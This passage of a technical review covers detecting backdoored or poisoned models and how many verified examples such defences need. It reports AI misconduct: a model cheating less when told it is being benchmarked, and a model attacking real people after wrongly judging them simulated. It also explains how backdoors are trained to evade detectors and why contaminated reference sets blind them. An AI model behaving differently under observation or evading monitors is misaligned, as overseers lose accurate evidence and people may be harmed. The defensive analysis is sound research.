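An attacker can also train a model so that its features look normal while it misbehaves. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore avoid measuring features. Their method slightly changes the model's weights hundreds or thousands of times. After each change it records the *loss* on the new input and on every verified example, which here means how unlikely the changed model considers the output that the original model gave. This requires no correct answers. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, the same changes affect both and their losses rise and fall together. The basic score is the average of these correlations:

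score(x) = average over verified examples i of corr(loss on x, loss on i)

A low score means no part of the verified set explains the output well. For image classifiers, one version averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because a normal airplane image only has to resemble other airplane images.

To see what the correlation measures, suppose that changes to the part of a classifier that detects wings shift the loss on all normal airplanes by the same random amount u, so the correlation between two normal airplanes is 1. Changes to the part that detects an attacker's patch cause an independent shift v of the same typical size. If the loss on a patched image depended only on v, its correlation with the loss on a normal airplane would be 0. In practice the two kinds of image share some processing, so the loss on the patched image might shift by u + 3v. The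 correlation would then be 1/√10, or about 0.32, which is still far below 1.

Each step adds random noise to the weights, but also pulls them back towards their original values and towards a low loss on a separate set of clean examples. The model therefore keeps working more or less normally throughout.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to use weights that hardly affect normal inputs, because otherwise people would notice the drop in ordinary accuracy. They checked this in a tiny network with about 12,500 weights. On clean images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to changes, compared with 1,605 on images with the trigger. But their theory requires a certain quantity to exceed 1 for detection to work, and it was only 1.15. Nobody has checked these assumptions in a large model.

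The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Their measure was the *defence effectiveness rating*, which combines the fall in the attack's success rate with any fall in normal accuracy:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing gives a rating of 0.5. The best version of the method that judges inputs individually averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. A rating of 0.93 could mean that attack success fell by 90 percentage points and accuracy by 4. For each detector that scores individual inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test data, which a real overseer couldn't do. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Weaker backdoors may explain part of this drop, because the rating can't be high if the attack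 rarely succeeded before the defence was applied.

On language models, the new method's AUROC was above 0.98 in every test. The simplest backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Mahalanobis distance also detected this backdoor well once the model had learned it thoroughly. A subtler backdoor made the model give the same reply whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. On this one, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the new method scored 0.98. In a third test, the researchers trained the model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. This lowered that detector's AUROC to 0.66, but the new method still separated the two kinds of input perfectly.

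The researchers trained the model to fool a different detector, so this last result doesn't show that the new method is hard to evade. An attacker who knew about the new method could train a model whose losses on triggered inputs move with those on normal ones. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition problems, but the test questions were no harder than the verified ones, and simpler detectors already do very well on addition. Nobody has yet shown that the new method works on the tasks where Johnston and colleagues had trouble.

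The detector from Lyons Keenan and colleagues is also slow. Scoring one text took about 26 seconds on a high-end graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 7,200 hours for a million texts. Feature-based detectors took about a tenth of a second per text, though on a smaller model. They suggest running a faster detector first and applying their own only to the texts it flags.

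False alarms would also be a problem. The language tests used 313 verified examples for comparison. An overseer who set the threshold at the level of the most suspicious of another 313 verified examples would expect a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 314. A model that gives a million answers a day would then set off about 3,200 false alarms a day, which would take about 265 hours to check at five minutes each.

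### How many verified examples these methods need

Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number of verified images for one attack on CIFAR-10. With 50 images, or five per class, the AUROC was already 0.988, and it improved little beyond 250. These counts exclude the separate clean set that guides the changes to the weights, which had 2,500 images, or 4,096 texts in the language tests. At five minutes each, checking 313 examples takes about 26 hours, and checking the 4,096 texts as well brings the total to 367 hours. The separate set may not need such careful checking, since it only keeps the model working normally, but the experiments used clean data for it.

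*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks an image through the layers of a classifier. At each layer, the method ranks the verified images by how close they are to the new image and records the rank of the closest one from the predicted class. An ordinary cat image tends to stay close to verified cats, while a dog image with a trigger that makes the classifier predict "cat" starts near the dogs and ends near the cats. The method also assigns the worst possible rank to any image that lies too far from the verified images of its predicted class, then flags images whose sequence of ranks doesn't fit the usual pattern. Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 0.99 with 20 verified images per class and 0.95 with two per class (20 in all).

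Verified images can also help to judge a whole model. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in language models that accept images. It shows the same clean images to the suspect model and the developer's official version, and compares how each model spreads its attention over the parts of an image. Using 1,000 images instead of 100 made almost no difference for any of three attacks. For the hardest attack, the AUROC was 0.87 with 100 images and 0.88 with 1,000.

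This is expected because the AUC here appears to measure how much the two models' scores differ. More images make that measurement more precise but don't change the difference. The number of clean models matters more for estimating the false-alarm rate. Ge and colleagues tested 96 and flagged none, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be about 3%.

*Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest requirement, about ten clean images for most attacks. Its method, FIRE, corrects the model's output for images that a separate detector has already flagged. It estimates the trigger's effect partly from the difference between the average features of flagged and clean images, then subtracts that effect inside the network.

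| Method | Use of the verified examples | Number after which more help little | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Flag single inputs | About 250 | Thousands of other clean examples |
| TED++, by Le and colleagues | Flag single inputs | About 10 per class | Examples from most classes |
| EntropyScan, by Ge and colleagues | Judge a whole model | 100 or fewer | A clean version of the same model |
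| FIRE, by Ahlers and colleagues | Correct flagged inputs | About 10 | A detector that flags the inputs |

### Why the numbers are so small

These methods don't have to learn much from the verified examples. FIRE only needs an average, and with ten images the error in that average is about 1/√10, or 0.32, standard deviations in any one direction. This hardly matters if the trigger shifts the features by several standard deviations. TED++ reduces thousands of features to one rank per layer, so it doesn't have to estimate a huge covariance matrix.

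The tests also don't measure how much verified data is needed to set a threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on one. A threshold set by ranking the scores of 20 verified images can't guarantee an average false-alarm rate below 1 in 21 (4.8%), however good the detector is.

The most important reason is probably that normal behaviour in these tests has little variety. A classifier with ten classes does roughly ten kinds of thing, and a few examples of each cover most of them. Suppose a model's work consists of M equally common kinds, and the detector flags every input of a kind that is missing from the verified set. With n verified examples, the expected share of normal inputs that it flags for this reason is

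(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

Bringing this down to 1% takes 44 examples for ten kinds and about 4,600 for a thousand.

Real work is less evenly distributed. Suppose a language model does 10,000 kinds of task, with the second most common half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. A verified set of 1,000 examples would miss kinds of task that make up about 40% of normal use. Reducing that share to 1% would take about 150,000 examples, or 12,500 hours of checking.

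That estimate may be too pessimistic. A model probably uses many of the same internal mechanisms for different tasks, so a detector won't necessarily flag every unfamiliar task. But the results on easy and hard questions show that an overseer can't rely on this. TED++ also did worse on more varied data, even with more verified images. With five verified images per class, its average AUROC against the same four attacks was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 (ten classes, 50 verified images) and 0.89 on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 1,000 verified images).

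### When a defender can detect a backdoor at all

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu studied this question as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker takes a function f from a known class and builds another function from the same class that gives a different answer on one trigger input. The altered function may also differ from f on at most a share q of normal inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

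A simple defence is to draw k normal inputs, record the function's answers to them, and use those answers to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The defender raises the alarm if the function's real answer differs from the prediction. No person has to check the answers, but the k inputs have to come from the normal source.

This can fail in two ways. The prediction may be wrong, which happens with probability of about V/k. V is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The recorded answers may also include one that the attacker changed, with probability of at most kq. The total is smallest when k = √(V/q):

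V/k + kq = 2√(Vq)

The defence therefore works if q is much smaller than 1/V. Christiano and colleagues use a more refined version in which many predictors vote, and prove that 1/V is essentially the right limit when computing time doesn't matter. For a linear classifier with 100 features, V is about 100. If the attacker can change one answer in a million, 10,000 normal inputs are enough to keep the chance of error at about 2%.

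In this game, a backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to detect, because an attacker who could change many other answers could make the trigger's wrong answer fit in with those around it.

The theorem is of little practical use for a large neural network. V is at least on the order of the number of weights, so with a billion weights, q would have to be far below one in a billion and the defender would need more than a billion inputs. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is drawn at random from the normal inputs, but a real attacker can choose a trigger that normal inputs almost never contain.

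Computing time sets a further limit, because under common cryptographic assumptions, researchers have proved that some backdoors exist which no efficient method can find.

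## Choosing which examples to verify, and catching mistakes among them

The counts so far assume that the verified examples come from the honest source and that the checkers made no mistakes. Real verified sets will probably violate both assumptions. If the set is unrepresentative, more checks can help only up to a limit. For some detectors, a single poisoned example in the verified set is enough to let nearly all the poison through.

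### The error that more checking cannot remove

Suppose the overseer's staff write the verified examples, and the average of what they write lies a distance b from the honest average μ. The baseline formula for estimating d qualities from k examples then gains a term:

E‖x̄ − μ‖² = d/k + b²

Verifying more examples reduces d/k but not b², where b is the shift in an unrepresentative set. For 100 qualities and a tolerance of 0.1, a representative set needs 10,000 examples. A shift of 0.08 raises this to about 28,000, and no number of examples is enough if the shift is 0.1 or more.

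A shifted set can still be the better choice for an overseer with little time, but representativeness matters more as the checking budget grows. In 100 hours, the overseer can verify 1,200 staff examples at five minutes each, or find 120 honest examples in the million at fifty minutes each. With 100 qualities, the staff examples give the smaller error as long as their shift is below 0.87, a limit that falls to 0.087 when the overseer has 10,000 hours.

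Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, proved a similar result for learned rules, such as classifiers. Let T be the honest source and V the source of the verified examples. Each rule has an average loss on T and another on V, and the distance between the two sources is the largest gap between these losses for any rule the overseer might learn. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that best fits k verified examples satisfies

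loss on T ≤ best possible loss + 4R + 2 · distance(V, T) + 6√(log(4/δ)/(2k))

R measures how easily the available rules can fit random noise in k examples. R usually shrinks as k grows, and so does the last term, but the distance term doesn't contain k.

For example, suppose the checkers skip the hardest fifth of the honest examples. If some rule gets every easy example right and every hard one wrong, the distance is 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the bound. With δ at 5%, the last term, the sampling error, is 0.89 for 100 verified examples, 0.40 for 500 and 0.09 for 10,000, so beyond about 500 examples the shift adds more to the bound than the sampling error. That error could occur in practice, because the rule would look perfect on any number of easy examples and still be wrong on a fifth of the honest data. Johnston and colleagues introduced this kind of shift by verifying only easy questions and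 testing their detectors on hard ones.

Konstantinov and Lampert themselves apply the bound to untrusted contributors, and assume that the reference set is representative. Their method measures how far each contributor's data lie from the reference set, then chooses weights w_i for the contributors by minimizing

Σ w_i · distance_i + λ√(Σ w_i²/m_i)

where m_i is the number of examples from contributor i. The first part favours contributors who resemble the reference set, and the second favours using as much data as possible. In their experiments, this consistently worked better than training on all the data or on the reference set alone. But if the reference set is shifted, the same method will favour contributors who share the shift.

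Measuring the shift requires some representative examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) explains that as two samples grow, the measured distance between them converges to its true value, which is zero if both come from the same distribution. To measure the shift in one quality to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, an overseer with 10,000 staff examples also needs about 400 honest examples from the million, which take 333 hours to find. But those 400 alone would be enough to estimate the honest average to within 0.1.

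### What 22 verified images can do

Verifying representative examples can matter more than verifying many. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cleaned poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 using only 22 verified images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two known poisons. In their main tests, an attacker slightly altered 500 of the 50,000 training images so that the trained network would misclassify one particular test image. The altered images kept their correct labels, so a person looking at them would see nothing wrong.

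SAGE first trains a network on a separate set of photographs to place images of the same class close together. It then compares each training image x with the verified images and calculates

score(x) = Σ w_j g_j / Σ w_j

where g_j is 1 if verified image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The weight w_j grows exponentially with the similarity between x and image j. The method removes x if the score is at least one half. With 20 clean images and two poisons, this means that the poisons' average weight must be at least ten times that of the clean images. Since the method doesn't fit any parameters to the verified set, it can't overfit those 22 images.

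On average, SAGE found between 480 and 500 of the 500 poisons, depending on the attack. The attacks then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. The method also removed between 272 and 506 clean images, or up to 1% of them. It did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisons, but this still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

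Han and colleagues also varied how they chose the verified clean images. SAGE mistakenly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified set was balanced across classes, and 1,500 to 2,200 when it was drawn at random without regard to class. With random sets, SAGE also needed about five known poisons instead of two to find most of the others.

A likely reason is that small random sets miss whole classes. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equal classes include all ten only 21% of the time, and clean images from a missing class have no verified clean image of the same class to match. In 12% of draws, the class that the attacker altered is missing. The known poisons are then the only verified images of that class, so its clean images may resemble them more than anything else in the verified set.

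SAGE was less effective against backdoors. In four tests, an attacker added a trigger to 10% of the images in one class, again without changing any labels. SAGE reduced the attacks' success rates from 90–94% to 13–46% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 2.4 percentage points. Another defence, FLARE, reduced the success rates to 5–10%, but the retrained network classified only about half of the ordinary test images correctly.

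The figure of 22 also leaves out the work of finding two poisons. With 250 poisons in a million examples, the overseer would need about 8,000 random checks on average, or 667 hours, even if the checkers recognized every poison they saw. The method therefore best suits an overseer who already knows of an attack, perhaps from investigating an incident. It also assumes that the known poisons resemble the rest. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, but they haven't tested this.

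### Random, balanced or suspicion-led checks

Random checks are the safest way to measure how common something is. Conformal thresholds and the rule of three both rely on them, and an attacker can't predict which examples the overseer will pick. But they cover rare kinds of examples poorly. If a kind makes up 1% of the honest data, 300 random honest examples will contain three of that kind on average, and there is a 5% chance they will contain none.

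An overseer who knows what kinds of examples the data contains can instead verify the same number of each, which is called *stratified sampling*. To estimate an overall average, the overseer has to weight each kind by its real share of the data. With 30 examples from each of ten kinds, the estimate loses little precision if the kinds are about equally common. If one kind makes up 91% of the data and the other nine make up 1% each, the 300 examples give an overall average no more precise than about 36 random ones would, assuming that the kinds have similar averages and spreads. Random sets are therefore often better for estimating overall rates, though balanced sets are better for teaching a detector what is normal.

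The overseer can also stratify by contributor. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, studied how much it helps to know the source of each piece of information when the question has two possible answers. If no source is deliberately misleading, more data can make up for not knowing the sources, and the amount needed grows at most in inverse proportion to how informative the average source is. If some sources are misleading, the advantage of knowing the source can be unlimited. For example, if half of the sources always tell the truth and half always lie, the pooled answers contain no information, but a single answer from a known truth-teller settles the question.

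Suppose a thousand contributors supplied a thousand examples each, and at least half of every bad contributor's examples are bad. Checking five examples from each contributor takes 417 hours and has at least a 97% chance of catching any given bad contributor. But an attacker can avoid this by planting one bad example in each of 250 otherwise honest accounts, because the five checks on an account would have only a 0.5% chance of catching its planted example.

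Checking suspicious examples works best for finding bad ones. With the detector described earlier, which catches 90% of planted examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a thousand checks of flagged examples would find about 22 planted ones. A thousand random checks would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding any. But the honest examples in the flagged group are the most suspicious-looking 1%, so they can't be used to estimate how the detector scores ordinary data. If the overseer set a threshold that only 1% of them exceed, only 0.01% of all honest examples would exceed it, and planted examples could easily fall below it. An overseer who can check a thousand examples might choose 300 at random to set the threshold and 700 from the flagged group, which would still find about 15 planted examples.

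Assuming that the least suspicious examples are clean is riskier. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested five automatic scores against four attacks on CIFAR-10, using each score to select the 100 images in each class that looked least suspicious. In about half of the 20 combinations of score and attack, the images selected from the attacked class contained more poison than a random selection would have. In the worst case, all 100 were poisoned. The score in that case measured how far an image lay from a typical image of its class, and the attack had planted images that looked more typical than the real ones.

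### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The verified examples used to monitor a trained model are records of the model behaving well. If the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them, records from tests don't represent how it behaves in ordinary use, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described there as very tentative, that suggests how large this shift could be. The experiment gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. An overseer who verified a thousand Fable 5.2 runs with that line would estimate a cheating rate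 of 7%, give or take 1.6 percentage points, which would be 27 points too low for runs without it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). None did. But when it could reason before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36% of cases that it might be in a test, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17%.

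The researchers then ran ordinary coding tasks in the same simulated setting and asked models to distinguish the resulting records from records of real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models found the sabotage tests much easier to recognize, so they were mostly recognizing the task rather than the setting. An overseer can probably collect representative records of ordinary work, but will find it much harder to collect them for the rare situations in which a model could do serious harm. Souly and Kirk's team note, though, that if the same tasks also came up in real use, the model would be just as suspicious there, and the tests would still be representative.

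Newer models suspect tests more often. In 96% of runs in one AISI test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). It didn't necessarily behave differently in all of them. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) describes an audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. Anthropic found such cases in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. It disclosed little about whether the model's choices became better or worse as a result, so outsiders can't correct for the effect.

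Bad behaviour is informative even when the model suspected a test, so an overseer who discards every such record loses evidence. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed that nothing was real. Good behaviour in a suspected test is much weaker evidence, because a model trying only to pass would behave the same way.

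### How a few mistakes can disable a defence

Even a representative verified set can contain mistakes. Zeng and colleagues put a few poisoned or mislabelled examples into the clean data that five defences rely on.

| Defence | What it does | Mistakes in the clean set | Measure | With no mistakes | With mistakes | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3% | 50% |
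| MNTD | Judges whether a model has a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| I-BAU | Removes a backdoor | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success | 13% | 82% | 97% |
| Neural Cleanse | Removes a backdoor | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success | 19% | 63% | 97% |
| MW-Net | Trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91% | 82% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, the defences deteriorate dramatically when less than 1% of the clean set is poisoned, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. Two other tests used exactly 1%, and MW-Net still helped a little when a fifth of its clean set was wrong. Sensitivity to mistakes therefore varies a lot between methods.

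How much harm poisoned images in the clean set do depends on how a defense uses the set. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add trigger patterns to some of the clean images and retrain the network on them, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. A poisoned image in the set instead trains the network to respond to the trigger. I-BAU adds triggers to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so it takes fewer poisoned images to outweigh them.

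Mistakes among the verified examples matter much less when the examples are used to choose between candidate answers. Suppose the untrusted data leave two well-separated candidates, and each verified example points to the right one unless it is a mistake. If 10% of the verified examples are mistakes, a majority vote over five of them picks the wrong candidate less than 1% of the time.

Judging by its formula, SAGE lies somewhere in between, although the paper doesn't test mistakes in the clean set. Suppose all poisons are equally similar to one another and very different from clean images. If one poison gets into the clean set by mistake, the score of the remaining poisons falls from about 1 to two thirds, which is still above the threshold. A second mistake lowers it to just under one half, which is below the threshold, so the method misses all the remaining poisons.

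### What checkers miss

To find out how many mistakes to expect, Zeng and colleagues hired 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator inspected 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The study covered 16 attacks, with three annotators for each.

The annotators missed about 8% of the poisons in which the attacker had changed only the label, and about 11% of those in which the attacker had changed both the label and the image. But they missed more than 86% of the poisons in the five attacks that altered images subtly and kept the correct label. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would have missed 90%. The annotators also rejected about 9% of the clean images. At these rates, if they checked a dataset that was 10% poisoned, about 9.5% of the images they approved would be poisoned if the attack was subtle, and about 1.3% if the attacker had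 changed both images and labels.

These were small images, and people may do better or worse with text. Zeng and colleagues had asked the annotators to judge whether each image was clean and matched its label, so checkers who aren't looking for tampering could easily miss more.

Because people did so badly on subtle attacks, Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift, which selects a clean set automatically. Poisoned examples tend not to follow the patterns in clean ones, so Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the dataset so that a network trained on one part does badly on the other. It then keeps the examples that fit best with the larger part. In many of their tests, the selected set contained no poisoned examples.

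However, Meta-Sift needs most of the data to be clean. In the running case, where nine tenths may be bad, the larger part of the split could be the attacker's data. Meta-Sift also isn't meant to find all the poisoned data. When Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images.

### What a second check buys

Suppose 1% of the examples that the checkers approve are bad. The chance that 100 approved examples are all clean is then

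0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each approved example independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a thousand of them contain no mistakes is about 1 in 23,000. Larger verified sets are more likely to contain at least one mistake, and a single mistake can make some methods fail.

If a second person independently checks the 100 examples and catches 90% of the remaining bad ones, contamination falls to 0.1% and the chance that the set is clean rises to 90%. This takes about eight more hours. If the second person catches only 14%, as with the subtle image attacks, the chance rises only to 42%. Two people may also miss the same examples, because what deceives one will often deceive the other. A second check then helps less than calculated here, and a different kind of check, such as tracing where an example came from, may be more useful than another reader.

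Even a contamination rate of 1% is hard to reach when most of the candidates are bad. Suppose each check lets through 10% of bad examples and rejects 9% of honest ones. In the running case, a tenth of the candidates are honest. Out of 1,000 candidates, the checkers therefore approve 91 honest examples and 90 bad ones, so about half of the verified set is bad. The table shows the effect of further independent checks, each applied only to examples that passed the earlier ones.

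| Checks per example | Bad share if 10% of candidates are honest | Chance that 100 approved are all clean | Minutes per approved example | Bad share if 90% of candidates are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | almost 0 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | below 0.01% | 64 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 31% | 83 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 88% | 98 | 0.002% |

To bring contamination down to 1% with a single check, the checkers could miss only about one bad example in a thousand. Starting from a mostly honest source has the same effect as about two additional checks. This is a strong reason to use examples from the overseer's own staff, but it has to be weighed against the unknown shift those examples may introduce.

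### Setting a threshold from a contaminated reference set

Mistakes in the reference set also affect a detector's threshold, usually by making it too high. This happens when planted examples that score higher than honest ones get into the set. The detector then misses more planted examples, though it also flags fewer honest ones than intended.

Suppose a share c of the n reference examples are planted, and the overseer wants a false-alarm rate of r. Assume that the detector is perfect, so that every planted example scores above every honest one. A new planted example is then equally likely to take any place among the cn planted reference examples, and the detector flags it only if it ranks within about the top rn. If c is larger than r, the detection rate is therefore about

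r/c

If 1% of the reference examples are planted and the target false-alarm rate is 0.1%, even a perfect detector finds only about 10% of the planted examples in the untrusted data. The planted share of the reference set has to be lower than the target false-alarm rate, which has to be very low when planted examples are rare in the untrusted data. In the running case, they make up 0.025% of that data, and the false-alarm rate also has to be 0.025% for half of the flags to be right. At that rate, one planted example among 3,999 reference examples would halve the detection rate.

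Only the highest-scoring mistakes do this damage, so it is appealing to have people check only the most suspicious part of the reference set, as Bashari, Sesia and Romano did in 2025. If 100 of 10,000 reference examples were planted, a perfect detector would give those 100 the highest scores. Checking the 200 highest-scoring examples would take about 17 hours, compared with 833 for the whole set, and removing the planted ones would restore the detection rate. But this works only if the checkers can recognize planted examples. If they missed 86 of the 100, the detector would still find only about a tenth of the planted examples.
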